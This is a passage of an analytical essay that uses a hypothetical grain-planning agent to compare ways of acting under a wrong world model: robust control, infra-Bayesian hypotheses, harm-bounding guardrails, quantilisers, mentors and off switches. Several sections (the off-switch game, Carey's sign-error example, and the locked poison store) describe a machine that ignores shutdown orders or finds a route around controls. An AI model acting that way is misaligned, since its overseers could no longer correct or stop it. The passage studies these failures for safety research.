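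Suppose the agent's approximating model has b = 0.3 in eight-ninths of districts and b = 1.2 in the remaining, fragile ninth, an average of 0.4. The agent then expects to gain 4 tonnes per district from a full cull. If the opponent raises the share of fragile districts to two-ninths, the expected gain falls to 8 − 36 × 2/9 = 0. The divergence between these two models is about 0.05, so even a survey that revealed b exactly in 20 districts would shift the log-odds between them by only one on average. An agent that guards against every model it could not yet have ruled out would therefore not cull the sparrows. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent's *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* similarly uses the theory of statistical detection to decide how much error a decision maker should guard against, given the historical record.

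This works because the approximating model already includes some districts where a cull does harm. If an agent is certain that b = 0 everywhere and is unsure only about the weather, which varies equally whether or not it culls, the opponent lowers both forecasts by the same amount and the agent still kills every sparrow. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) quotes a related objection from Levin and Williams (2003), that the robustness of such rules "may be somewhat illusory" because policymakers face far more uncertainty than a neighbourhood of one model contains. Guarding against error also does not always mean doing less. The same history shows that robust control in monetary policy has often recommended stronger reactions than the original model did, depending on how economists described the uncertainty.

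### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is meant to work even when none of the agent's hypotheses is a complete model of the world. A hypothesis assigns each action a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes. The world may follow any distribution in that set, and may switch between them from one season to the next, even in response to what the agent has done. One hypothesis might be that villages with sparrows harvest an average of 55 to 65 tonnes and villages without them 35 to 45. It is true as long as expected harvests stay within those ranges, regardless of the weather, the pests and what the farmers do.

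Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define the value of an action x under a hypothesis h as

v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E[r(x, y)],

where y is an outcome drawn from P and r is the reward. The value of the best action under the true hypothesis is V*. Regret over T rounds is T × V* minus the total expected reward. In the example V* is 55, so an agent with little regret harvests an average of about 55 tonnes or more. This is a lower standard than the best possible harvest, but the agent can meet it without learning what determines harvests within the ranges.

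Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove that for two broad classes of problem, some agent can keep its regret over T rounds to roughly the order of √T. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on average regret per round falls to about a tenth. They do not show that the method can be computed in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for hypotheses that consist of linear constraints on the average outcome of each action, and show that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard.

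A simpler version of the algorithm shows how an agent can learn a partial hypothesis. The agent repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average falls outside the range it had considered possible, it widens the range. It then chooses an action it has too little information about or, if there is none, the action with the best estimated worst case. The agent never has to learn about possibilities that do not occur. But it has to try unfamiliar actions, so in the village it might kill the sparrows to learn the effect. The guarantee also assumes that every round starts afresh with the same choices.

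Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agents of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which gives a point 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the 70% option also has some chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent considers safe and risky worlds without giving them probabilities, while the Bayesian agents start with a prior.

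When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent with a prior of only 1% for risk had a catastrophe in 65% of its runs. The infra-Bayesian agent had one in 4% of its runs, as did a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, while a Bayesian agent with the correct prior had one in 1.5% of its runs. But the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent. An agent would lose 39.6 points by choosing the worse option 99 times in a safe world. The designers built the possibility of the trap into every agent, so the test shows protection against a badly weighted prior but not what happens when an agent's models omit the true danger.

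### Bounding the probability of harm

An agent could also use a set of hypotheses only to veto dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them correct. If a majority is wrong, a vote may approve a disastrous action. But the highest probability of harm predicted by any member is always at least as high as the one predicted by the member with the correct theory.

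Their guardrail works as follows.

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it.
3. Calculate the probability of harm from the proposed action under each remaining theory, and take the highest.
4. Reject the action if this figure exceeds a chosen threshold.

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the figure in step 3 never falls below the true probability of harm, however long the agent runs. This is because the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability does not rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that the posterior ever falls to δ times the prior is at most δ. If it never falls that far, it stays above α and the true theory stays on the list.

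Suppose the grain agent assigns a prior of 1% to b = 1 and 99% to b = 0, and harm means a harvest below 50 tonnes. With δ at 5%, α must be below 0.0005. If b = 1 and the weather has a standard deviation of 4 tonnes, a full cull causes harm more than 99% of the time, so the guardrail rejects it before any trial. Averaging over the two theories instead gives a probability of harm of only about 1%, which many guardrails would accept.

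The veto also applies to theories that fit the same data equally well. Collecting more ordinary records doesn't change the relative weights of the two graphs of sparrows and insects, and both stay on the agent's list if their priors are large enough.

The guarantee requires realizability, so it shares the difficulties of that assumption. If the prior for b = 1 is zero, the guardrail approves the cull. If the prior is one in a million, α must be below 0.00000005, and the list may then include many far-fetched theories that rule out harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in simulations in which an agent chose among ten options and an unusually high reward caused an explosion. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values,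 it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit excessive caution, and suggest that theories covering only part of the world might remove the need for one complete, correct theory.

### When the set leaves out the truth

A set of models can be wrong just as a single model can. If the agent considers only values of b from 0 to 0.4, as in the verifier's unsound model, all these rules recommend killing the sparrows.

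One reply is to admit in advance that every model on the list may be wrong. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, surround a whole set Q of models with what they call a "protective belt". The value of an action is

min over p of { E_p[u] + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) },

where R is relative entropy. The opponent may use any distribution p, but pays more the further p is from the nearest listed model. A smaller λ expresses a greater fear of error.

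Suppose every listed model has b = 1.2 in fragile districts and b = 0.3 elsewhere, and puts the share of fragile districts between 5% and 15%. A full cull gains at least 2.6 tonnes on average under each model, so a plain worst-case agent kills every sparrow. With λ = 20, the cull's value falls to −3.3 tonnes and the agent spares the sparrows, but with λ = 50 the value is +0.7 tonnes and the agent kills them. The belt can therefore correct a modest omission if someone chooses λ well, but it cannot add fragile districts to a set of models that has none.

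Infra-Bayesians reply that a hypothesis that claims less is more likely to be true. They still have to assume that one of their partial hypotheses is correct, but Appel and Kosoy call this assumption much weaker and more realistic than ordinary realizability.

An agent can also make the right decision when its set of models excludes the true one. If b is really 5, an agent that considers only values from 0.3 to 1.2 still leaves the sparrows alone. But its guarantee about how bad things could get no longer holds, which would matter if it had already removed a few flocks by following the minimax-regret rule. Removing four flocks would then cause a loss of 36 tonnes instead of at most 5.6.

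### Paralysis and absurd fears

Widening the set makes it more likely to contain the truth, but harder to act on. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* distinguishes two standards. Under the stricter one, an agent prefers an action only if it is at least as good as the alternative under every prior in the set. With b between 0.3 and 1.2, neither killing the sparrows nor sparing them meets this standard. The worst-case rule always ranks the actions, but it may keep an agent from ever taking a worthwhile risk, as in the mostly safe worlds that Aryal and colleagues tested.

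How much this matters depends on the alternative. The village would lose at most 8 tonnes by sparing the sparrows, and a small trial would narrow the range. The agent could also ask a person when its hypotheses conflict. An agent facing a swarm of locusts has no such safe default, because waiting is dangerous too.

A single strange hypothesis can also determine the decision, even if nobody believes it. Suppose somebody adds the possibility that sparrows carry a blight that will destroy next year's entire harvest unless the village kills them all. The worst case for leaving them is now zero tonnes. The worst case for a full cull is 32 tonnes, when b is 1.2, because the cull prevents any blight. The worst-case agent therefore kills every sparrow.

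Evidence can remove some of these hypotheses. If a hypothesis implies that the blight should also have struck in earlier years, decades of normal harvests make it very unlikely, and both Bengio's cutoff and a test based on statistical detection would exclude it. But past harvests are not evidence against a blight that would first appear next year, just as a thousand harvests could not end the village's fear of skipping the annual cull. The agent then has to rely on a low prior. A cutoff strict enough to remove every absurd fear may also remove a true warning that sounded absurd at first.

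### How much the set has to contain

Those who want the correct model first can rightly object that choosing the set of models already takes causal knowledge. Giving b a range of 0.3 to 1.2 assumes a causal arrow from sparrows to insects, which the grain agent's model lacked. Partial hypotheses and harm bounds likewise depend on someone thinking of the danger, or on a prior broad enough to include it.

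The amount of knowledge needed is much smaller, though. Under the worst-case rule, the planners would spare the sparrows whenever the top of the range for b is above one half. Under minimax regret, if the choice is all or nothing, they would spare them whenever the two ends of the range add up to more than one. A range of 0 to 1.1 meets both conditions. Zhu Xi could have proposed it from what he already knew about the birds' diet and Prussia's pests, plus a rough idea of how much damage insects could do, without measuring b or explaining what else controls insects. The planners could have accepted the same range while still believing that b was probably 0.

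## The view that a limited or supervised optimiser can live with a wrong model

An agent that believes b = 0 does little harm if something stops it from acting fully on that belief. People can limit how far it acts on the belief, or give someone else the power to overrule it. The agent still has the wrong model in both cases, so these methods work only when the limit or the decision to overrule is based on something outside that model.

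### Penalties on impact

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim objects that if the agent's model is wrong, its impact penalties will be wrong too. This is true of a penalty on the changes the agent predicts in insect populations, but not of a penalty on flocks killed, which anyone can count.

A penalty on flocks killed does not have to stop the agent completely. Suppose the penalty is zero for the first two flocks the agent kills and two tonnes for each one after that. The agent expects to gain one tonne per flock, so it kills exactly two, and the village loses 2 tonnes instead of 20. According to the agent's model, the village would have gained 18 more tonnes without the penalty.

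Two well-known impact measures fall between these cases. Relative reachability penalises an agent for closing off situations it could otherwise have reached. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a list of other goals. The agent has to estimate both quantities, so either measure can miss the insects. But even the agent that believes b = 0 knows it could not easily get 20 flocks back after killing them all. Relative reachability would therefore penalise the full cull, and so would attainable utility preservation if one of the listed goals involved keeping birds. The penalty would prevent the cull only if it outweighed the 20 tonnes the agent expects to gain.

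### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits the agent without anyone deciding which side effects matter. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The agent starts from a base distribution, a trusted set of actions each with a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by its own forecasts, keeps the top-ranked ones that make up a fraction q of the total probability, and draws one at random according to their probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-ranked action in the base.

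Suppose the base is what villages did before the campaign, and 1% of them killed every sparrow. With q = 0.1 and b = 1, the results are as follows.

| Action | Share of villages | Agent's forecast | Quantiliser's probability | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all 20 flocks | 90% | 60 | 0% | 0 |
| Cull two flocks | 9% | 62 | 90% | 2 |
| Kill every sparrow | 1% | 80 | 10% | 20 |

The villages lose an average of 0.38 tonnes, the quantiliser loses 3.8 and an ordinary optimiser loses 20.

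The quantiliser can never lose more than ten times as much as the base on average. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the quantiliser's. Keeping a fraction q of the distribution and scaling it up to a total of 1 multiplies each probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantiliser's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base's. The derivation uses no forecast of c, so the bound holds even if the agent's model leaves out insects. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that every safeguard inherits the model's error. Taylor also showed that no other method gets a higher expected score under the same limit on how much more likely any action can become.

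The bound is useful only if harmful actions are rare enough in the base distribution. A 0.01-quantiliser with the same base always kills every sparrow, because killing them all fills the top 1%. A base drawn from what villages were doing during the campaign would contain many more culls. Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilising to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one, and ask where trusted distributions come from. The usual answer is long-standing human practice. Farmers who have always lived with sparrows may have no theory about insects, but their habits have survived many harvests, although those habits are less trustworthy once conditions change.

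Repeated decisions weaken the protection too. If the agent quantilises separately each season, the chance of at least one full cull in ten seasons rises from about 10% under the base to 65%. Three full culls in a row become 1,000 times as likely. The agent could instead quantilise once over ten-year plans. This restores the factor of ten, but the agent has to choose among whole plans that people might have followed.

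A quantiliser's guarantee also requires that unforeseen effects are never beneficial. Suppose 1% of villages kill their sparrows and unexpectedly lose 20 tonnes, while another 1% plant hedges and unexpectedly gain 20. These effects average zero across the base distribution, but a quantiliser may pick only the cull. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if unforeseen effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

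Carey tested quantilisers in three computer games in which the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the designer wanted the agent to hop, but the score rewarded leaning forward. Quantilisers beat ordinary optimisers in all three games. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 also clearly beat a simple imitator at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two games, including pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applied. The agents had to learn the base distribution from a few hundred or a few thousand human demonstrations, and the theorem does not cover errors in that learning.

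If the model were right (b = 0), caution would limit the quantiliser in the table to an average gain of 3.8 tonnes, when it could have gained 20. It would also never invent a method that nobody in the base had used, such as netting the fields. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that uniformly weaker optimisation would restrict an agent's planning too much to be a worthwhile safeguard. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AI said that nobody has settled how to train a quantiliser.

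The case for accepting that drawback depends on how much one distrusts the agent's beliefs. The *AISC team report*, from a 2023 research programme, points out that an agent with ideal beliefs about its own errors would do best with ordinary maximisation. Its team turned to weaker optimisation because agents rarely have such beliefs, and adding a second layer of beliefs about errors in the first raises the same problem.

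### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A mentor can supply the trusted actions one at a time. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome across a set of models, and that has a mentor who can act in its place.

1. Update its probabilities for a range of world-models, and for a range of models of how the mentor behaves.
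2. Take the most probable world-models, in order, until together they have more than a fraction β of the total probability.
3. Find the policy with the best worst-case value across those world-models.
4. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its current beliefs, and work out how well that mentor would do in that world.
5. Let the real mentor act if this figure exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 3.

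In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a coin and heads earns twice the reward, the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time.

The safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, for example the death of every sparrow in the village. The agent's hypotheses include a model that behaves exactly like the true world until E happens and then gives no reward ever again. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish this model from the true one, so their relative weights don't change. If β is high enough to keep it among the models in step 2, any policy that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then finds something else to do or defers to the mentor.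 Leike and Hutter used the same kind of punishing world to show how a bad prior can trap an agent in a foolish policy, but here it keeps the agent out of situations the mentor has not entered.

Let w be the prior probability of the true world and cw that of its twin. The probability that the agent never causes E, unless E has already happened, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw).

If w is 1% and c is 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires β to be 0.99995. Nobody has to describe E or recognise it as bad, as long as E is simple enough for the agent's class of models to include the twin.

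The theorem assumes that the true world is in that class. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption mild by including every computable world, but then no real computer could run the agent. In the village, the method could work even if the agent had ruled out b = 1. While all 20 flocks survive, the b = 0 model forecasts perfectly, so its punishing twin keeps its weight and the agent avoids a total cull. For the same reason, the agent would avoid being the first to net the fields.

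### Asking for help before irreversible errors

An agent that learns only by trial and error cannot learn to avoid a mistake it can make only once. If one of two unfamiliar actions leads to lasting prosperity and the other to lasting ruin, it cannot tell which is which. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do. The agent must recognise when to ask, and must ask rarely enough to be useful.

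They assume what they call local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor considers right in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. This assumption is not enough by itself. If situations fall into many small regions, each with its own safe action, an agent that asks in only a few regions has to guess in the others. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but over enough rounds catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor would never have caused one.

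The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and reduces the weight of those that differ from the mentor's actions. Each round, the agent draws a policy from the list and asks for help if it finds no earlier, similar situation in which the mentor took the action this policy recommends. It also occasionally asks at random. If the policy recommends a cull and the mentor has never culled in similar conditions, the agent asks first, without needing an estimate of b.

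As the number of rounds grows, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds with a question go to zero. The bounds on them shrink more slowly when more features are needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million rounds with one feature are an added risk of 1% and 100,000 questions. With ten features, they are 52% and about 720,000 questions.

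*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn high rewards, in worlds where actions have permanent effects and nobody can reset the agent. It compares the agent with a mentor who started in the same state. Cohen and Hutter's performance result compares the two from whatever state the agent has reached, so an agent that had already ruined its village could satisfy it by doing as well as the mentor would from there. Cohen and Hutter need their separate result about unprecedented events to rule out such ruin.

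*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has nobody to ask for help. In each round it chooses between a safe option worth zero and a risky one worth at most 1 but possibly far below zero. The agent explores only situations close to those it knows, and widens that region when it has more rounds to learn in. Its average regret goes to zero if situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and similar situations have similar rewards. No method can achieve this if every situation is far from those the agent knows.

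In practice, agents are not good at noticing when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 experiment with the game CoinRun. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent ask an expert to take over. Two simple rules worked best: asking when the agent had no strongly preferred action, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking in randomly chosen levels.

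Language models did better in a 2025 test of 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as web browsers. The experimenters told the models to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The test did not include a prompt that urged safety without offering the option to quit, so some of the gain may have come from the reminder about safety. A model certain that b = 0 would treat negative consequences as ruled out, so these instructions would give it no reason to quit.

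### Deference through uncertainty

An agent that is unsure whether its plan is good may want a person to be able to stop it. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this in the off-switch game, where a machine can carry out its plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan to a person, who can allow it or switch the machine off. If U is the plan's value to the person, and the person allows the plan exactly when U is positive, proposing is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off.

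Suppose the grain agent assigns 60% probability to b = 0 and 40% to b = 1, and thinks its supervisor knows which is true. Killing every sparrow immediately has an expected gain of 4 tonnes. Proposing the cull has an expected gain of 12 tonnes, because the supervisor will forbid it if b = 1. But if the agent is certain that b = 0, it expects to gain 20 tonnes either way. If it also thinks there is a 1% chance that the supervisor would wrongly forbid the cull, the expected gain from proposing falls to 19.8 tonnes, so it acts without asking.

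*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming mistake can remove a machine's reason to obey. The machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the machine calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ. That is at least 2 whatever θ is, so the machine takes the risky option regardless of what the human recommends. In the 5% of cases where the error is present and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other case brought the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

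Adding a shutdown order does not help if the faulty machine decides for itself whether to obey, since it still expects to gain by continuing. If the designers force it to obey, the human can recommend the safe option and then order any machine that took the risky one to shut down. This policy earns 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the machine can reach its goal without passing through the stage where the shutdown order works, the faulty version takes that route and the average is negative again.

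Carey also considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large enough, even a working machine shuts down and achieves nothing. A reward equal to what the machine would expect from continuing is more promising, but it works only if avoiding the button leaves the machine worse off. If avoiding the button brings even a slight benefit, perhaps because the machine can reuse its parts, the faulty machine avoids it.

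Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem as a sign error. If the grain agent gives b = 1 a prior probability of one in a million and expects its supervisor to be wrong 1% of the time, an order to stop raises that probability to only about one in 10,000. The agent therefore concludes that the supervisor has probably made a mistake, and if its prior were zero, it would be certain of this.

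An agent could check its model by watching people before acting on its own, but the check can have the same faults as the model. In Carey's example, the agent has one label for two different actions. Suppose it classes both spraying insects and killing sparrows as "pest control". It watches a farmer spray every season and correctly predicts "pest control" each time, so it passes the check, but when it takes over, it kills the sparrows.

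### One small module instead of a correct prior

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should not depend on the whole prior and reward function being free of serious errors. He proposes a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, that checks for shutdown commands and can override everything else. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. These conditions should hold even if the prior, the rewards or the list of available actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not give one.

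Defenders of deference through uncertainty reply correctly that every method fails under some error, but methods differ in how much has to be right for them to work. The off-switch argument works only if the agent assigns enough probability to its plan being harmful and interprets the supervisor's orders sensibly. A locked store that releases only enough poison for two flocks a season works whatever the agent believes about insects.

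The lock is the easier part to verify. An agent that is sure the cull will save 20 tonnes has a reason to find another way to kill sparrows, such as nets, and the storekeeper cannot prevent that by guarding the poison. Carey's requirement that the agent have no incentive to get around the module therefore applies to the rest of the system, which may contain the error. The more capable the agent, the more likely it is to find a way around the lock.

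### When the overseer has the same wrong model

A working off switch is little use if the person who controls it also believes that b = 0 and so approves the cull. Plaut points out that replacing the overseer with a second AI system moves the problem to that system, which may also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

More frequent feedback does not necessarily help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites experiments in which training language-model agents only on short-term outcomes and an overseer's approval prevented them from cheating through multi-step plans. But the grain agent is not cheating. If insects multiply slowly, good early harvests will reward killing more sparrows, and the mistaken overseer will approve.

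People can be useful overseers without understanding the cause of the danger. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor might fail to recognise a disastrous sequence of actions but be very unlikely to carry it out by accident. A farmer who leaves the sparrows alone out of habit gives the agent a safe example to follow, even if the same farmer would have approved the cull after seeing the forecast. The agent should therefore copy what the farmer does rather than ask what the farmer thinks of its plan. A planner who is already organising culls would be a bad mentor whether the agent copied the planner's actions or asked for the planner's approval.

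Adding overseers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each of two overseers has a 30% chance of approving a harmful cull and their errors are independent, there is a 9% chance that both will approve it. If both learned about sparrows from the same pamphlet, that chance may still be 30%. In the 1958 sparrow campaign, a second planner would have added little. Zhu Xi could have been a useful check because he knew what had happened in Prussia, but he didn't have the power to stop the campaign.

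## First point of dispute: whether errors show up before they do harm

An agent can correct its model only after some observation conflicts with it. Updating, testing and supervision all depend on that conflict appearing early enough to prevent at least some of the harm. It may not appear in time if the agent's own actions produce data that fit the wrong model, if the world shifts in response to each correction, or if the damage comes late or is permanent.

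### The dieter's dilemma

The economist Ran Spiegler introduced the best-known example in *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2016). Each day a man decides whether to take a dietary supplement. He is healthy half the time, whatever he takes. A chemical in his blood is at an abnormal level only on days when he is unhealthy and has not taken the supplement. The true graph is

supplement → chemical level ← health,

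but he mistakes the symptom for the cause and believes

supplement → chemical level → health.

Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, works out what the supplement user does in the long run. Good health is worth 1, the supplement costs k, and q is the share of days on which the user takes it.

1. He estimates what the supplement does to the chemical. The level is always normal with the supplement and normal half the time without it.
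2. He estimates how health goes with the chemical. He is never healthy when the level is abnormal. The level is normal on the half of days when he is healthy, and on a share q of the other half. He is therefore healthy on 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5q) = 1/(1 + q) of normal days.
3. He multiplies the two. The supplement seems to raise his chance of being healthy by 1/(2(1 + q)).

The apparent benefit is 0.5 if he never takes the supplement and 0.25 if he always does, because the more often he takes it, the less a normal level reveals about his health. If k lies between those figures, his habit settles where the apparent benefit equals the cost:

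q = (1 − 2k)/(2k).

With k = 0.4, he takes the worthless supplement on a quarter of days, and with k = 0.3, on two-thirds. His average loss is kq = ½ − k, so within this range it rises as the supplement gets cheaper. Spiegler calls the result a personal equilibrium, in which his actions produce data that, interpreted through his model, justify those actions.

More data of the same kind will never change his mind, but a simple test would. His graph implies that once he knows the chemical level, knowing whether he took the supplement won't help him predict his health. In fact, on days with a normal level, he is always healthy if he skipped the supplement and healthy only half the time if he took it. Spiegler suggests why he might never check this: he may be looking at other correlations because of his model, or using the chemical as a substitute for health because health is hard to measure.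 Ambuehl and colleagues point out that the example assumes he follows his model dogmatically. The dilemma is therefore much less of a problem for agents that also test their graphs than for agents that only re-estimate the arrows they already have.

### Errors that average out

With k = 0.4, the dieter's model gives him an 80% chance of health with the supplement and 40% without it. He takes it a quarter of the time, so his forecasts average 50%, which is exactly right.

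Spiegler, in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?*, proves when this happens. He calls a graph perfect if it directly links any two variables it treats as causes of a third. Suppose an agent fits its graph to long-run data, observes one variable and forecasts the others. Its forecasts are right on average, for every possible true distribution, if and only if its graph is perfect. The dieter's chain is perfect because no variable in it has two causes. The grain agent's badly repaired graph, with its arrow from insects to sparrows, is also perfect because it directly links every pair of its three variables. An overseer who checks only whether forecasts run too high or too low will find nothing wrong with either graph.

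An imperfect graph can produce forecasts that are detectably wrong on average. In a version of Spiegler's numerical example, drought and pests always strike together, in half of all years. A warning flag goes up if either strikes, and pests ruin the harvest. An agent that thinks drought and pests are independent puts the probability of pests at two-thirds when the flag is up. Its forecast probability of ruin averages one-third over all years, but the harvest fails in half of them.

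The grain agent's original graph is imperfect too, since it has no link between sparrows and insects. But Spiegler also shows that when the variables are jointly normal, every graph gives correct averages. This is why the b = 0 model could pass a test of average harvests but fail a test of their spread.

### Controlling for the wrong variables

People also learn from data that other people's mistakes have shaped. Spiegler (2025), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, imagines parents who notice that children who play chess do well at maths. Chess actually has no effect on maths, and children like it exactly when they are good at maths. Suppose 10% of children like chess, success at maths is worth 1, and playing chess unwillingly is worth −0.5.

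If only the children who like chess play it, chess seems to guarantee success. Parents who believe this make every child play, and the average loss is 0.45. But as reluctant children take up the game, the players' results get worse, which is evidence that chess is less useful than it seemed. In equilibrium, parents make only one reluctant child in nine play, and the average loss is 0.05. If a share p of children like chess, the equilibrium loss is at most p(1 − p), which is 0.09 here and never more than a quarter.

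More careful parents might compare only children with similar backgrounds. If background matters only through its link with the child's tastes, the same bound holds as long as the parents' sets of control variables are nested, meaning that for any two parents with different sets, one controls for everything the other does and more. If the sets are not nested, the bound rises to the larger of p and 1 − p, which is 0.9 in the example.

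Spiegler's example of firms shows why. Half of them follow a financial analyst and half a technical analyst, and each firm makes a worthless investment when its analyst's assessment is favorable. Among financially sound firms, the only ones that don't invest are those whose technical analyst found problems. The firms that invest therefore do better, and the financial analyst concludes that investing is worthwhile. The technical analyst makes the same mistake about technically sound firms. Even if financial and technical soundness are independent and each occurs half the time, the average loss can reach a third of the value of success. Both errors would disappear if one of the analysts stopped controlling for anything.

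Acting on an error can even remove its cost. Spiegler (2021), in *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*, considers a public that forecasts inflation from money growth m and wrongly believes that employment drives inflation, when inflation drives employment. Its forecast is

m / (1 + τ(1 − λ)),

where τ is the variance of the noise in inflation divided by that in employment, and λ is the extent to which expected inflation cancels the effect of actual inflation on employment. The correct forecast is m. With τ = 1 and λ = 0, the public expects half the inflation it should. With λ = 1, its forecasts are as good as if its model were right, so the error stays hidden but does no harm to the forecasts.

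### Beliefs that survive their own consequences

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* extends this reasoning to misspecified models of any kind. An agent is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if its action is best given its belief, and its belief includes only the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence depends on the data the action produces, so changing the action can change which hypothesis is closest. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour settles, it settles at one of these equilibria.

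Suppose the grain agent keeps b = 0 but re-estimates the normal quantity of insects every season. It kills all the sparrows, expects 80 tonnes and harvests 40. It counts 30 units of insects and concludes that 30 is now normal. The next season it forecasts 40 tonnes and gets 40, and its forecasts are perfect from then on. It also calculates that bringing back 20 flocks would reduce the harvest to 20 tonnes, because it assumes the birds would eat grain and the insects would stay. The error showed up only once, as the first season's shortfall of 40 tonnes, which the agent attributed to a change in the normal quantity of insects.

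Trying both actions regularly does not always help. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches the student perform again. Both performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, but the instructor believes that the second equals the first plus the effect of her comment and some noise. Students she praises usually do worse next time, and students she criticises usually do better, so criticism seems to work. If a dishonest comment on a performance s lowers her payoff by 1.8|s|, she ends up criticising about 84% of students, whereas an honest instructor would criticise half.

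Cuimin Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) examines whether such beliefs last when the agent knows of an alternative. Ba's agent updates within one model and switches to a rival only when the rival fits the data better by some fixed factor. A wrong model can then persist even against the correct one. To do so, it must accurately predict what happens under the agent's settled behaviour, and the agent's prior must be concentrated tightly enough around the parameter values that give those predictions. Once the sparrows are dead, the grain agent's model can meet the first condition, because b = 0 with 30 units of insects and b = 1 both predict 40 tonnes. The instructor's model fails that condition because it predicts that outstanding students will stay outstanding, so a rival that allows for luck would fit better and better.

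Fudenberg and Lanzani's *Which Misperceptions Persist?* (2023) instead assumes that models spread when they lead to better actions. Each generation learns from the previous generation's data. A false belief can then persist even when another model fits the data better, if that other model leads to a worse action. For example, villagers who spare sparrows out of superstition would harvest more grain than a neighbour who had correctly measured how much grain the birds eat but had never considered the insects they also eat.

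### How well people notice

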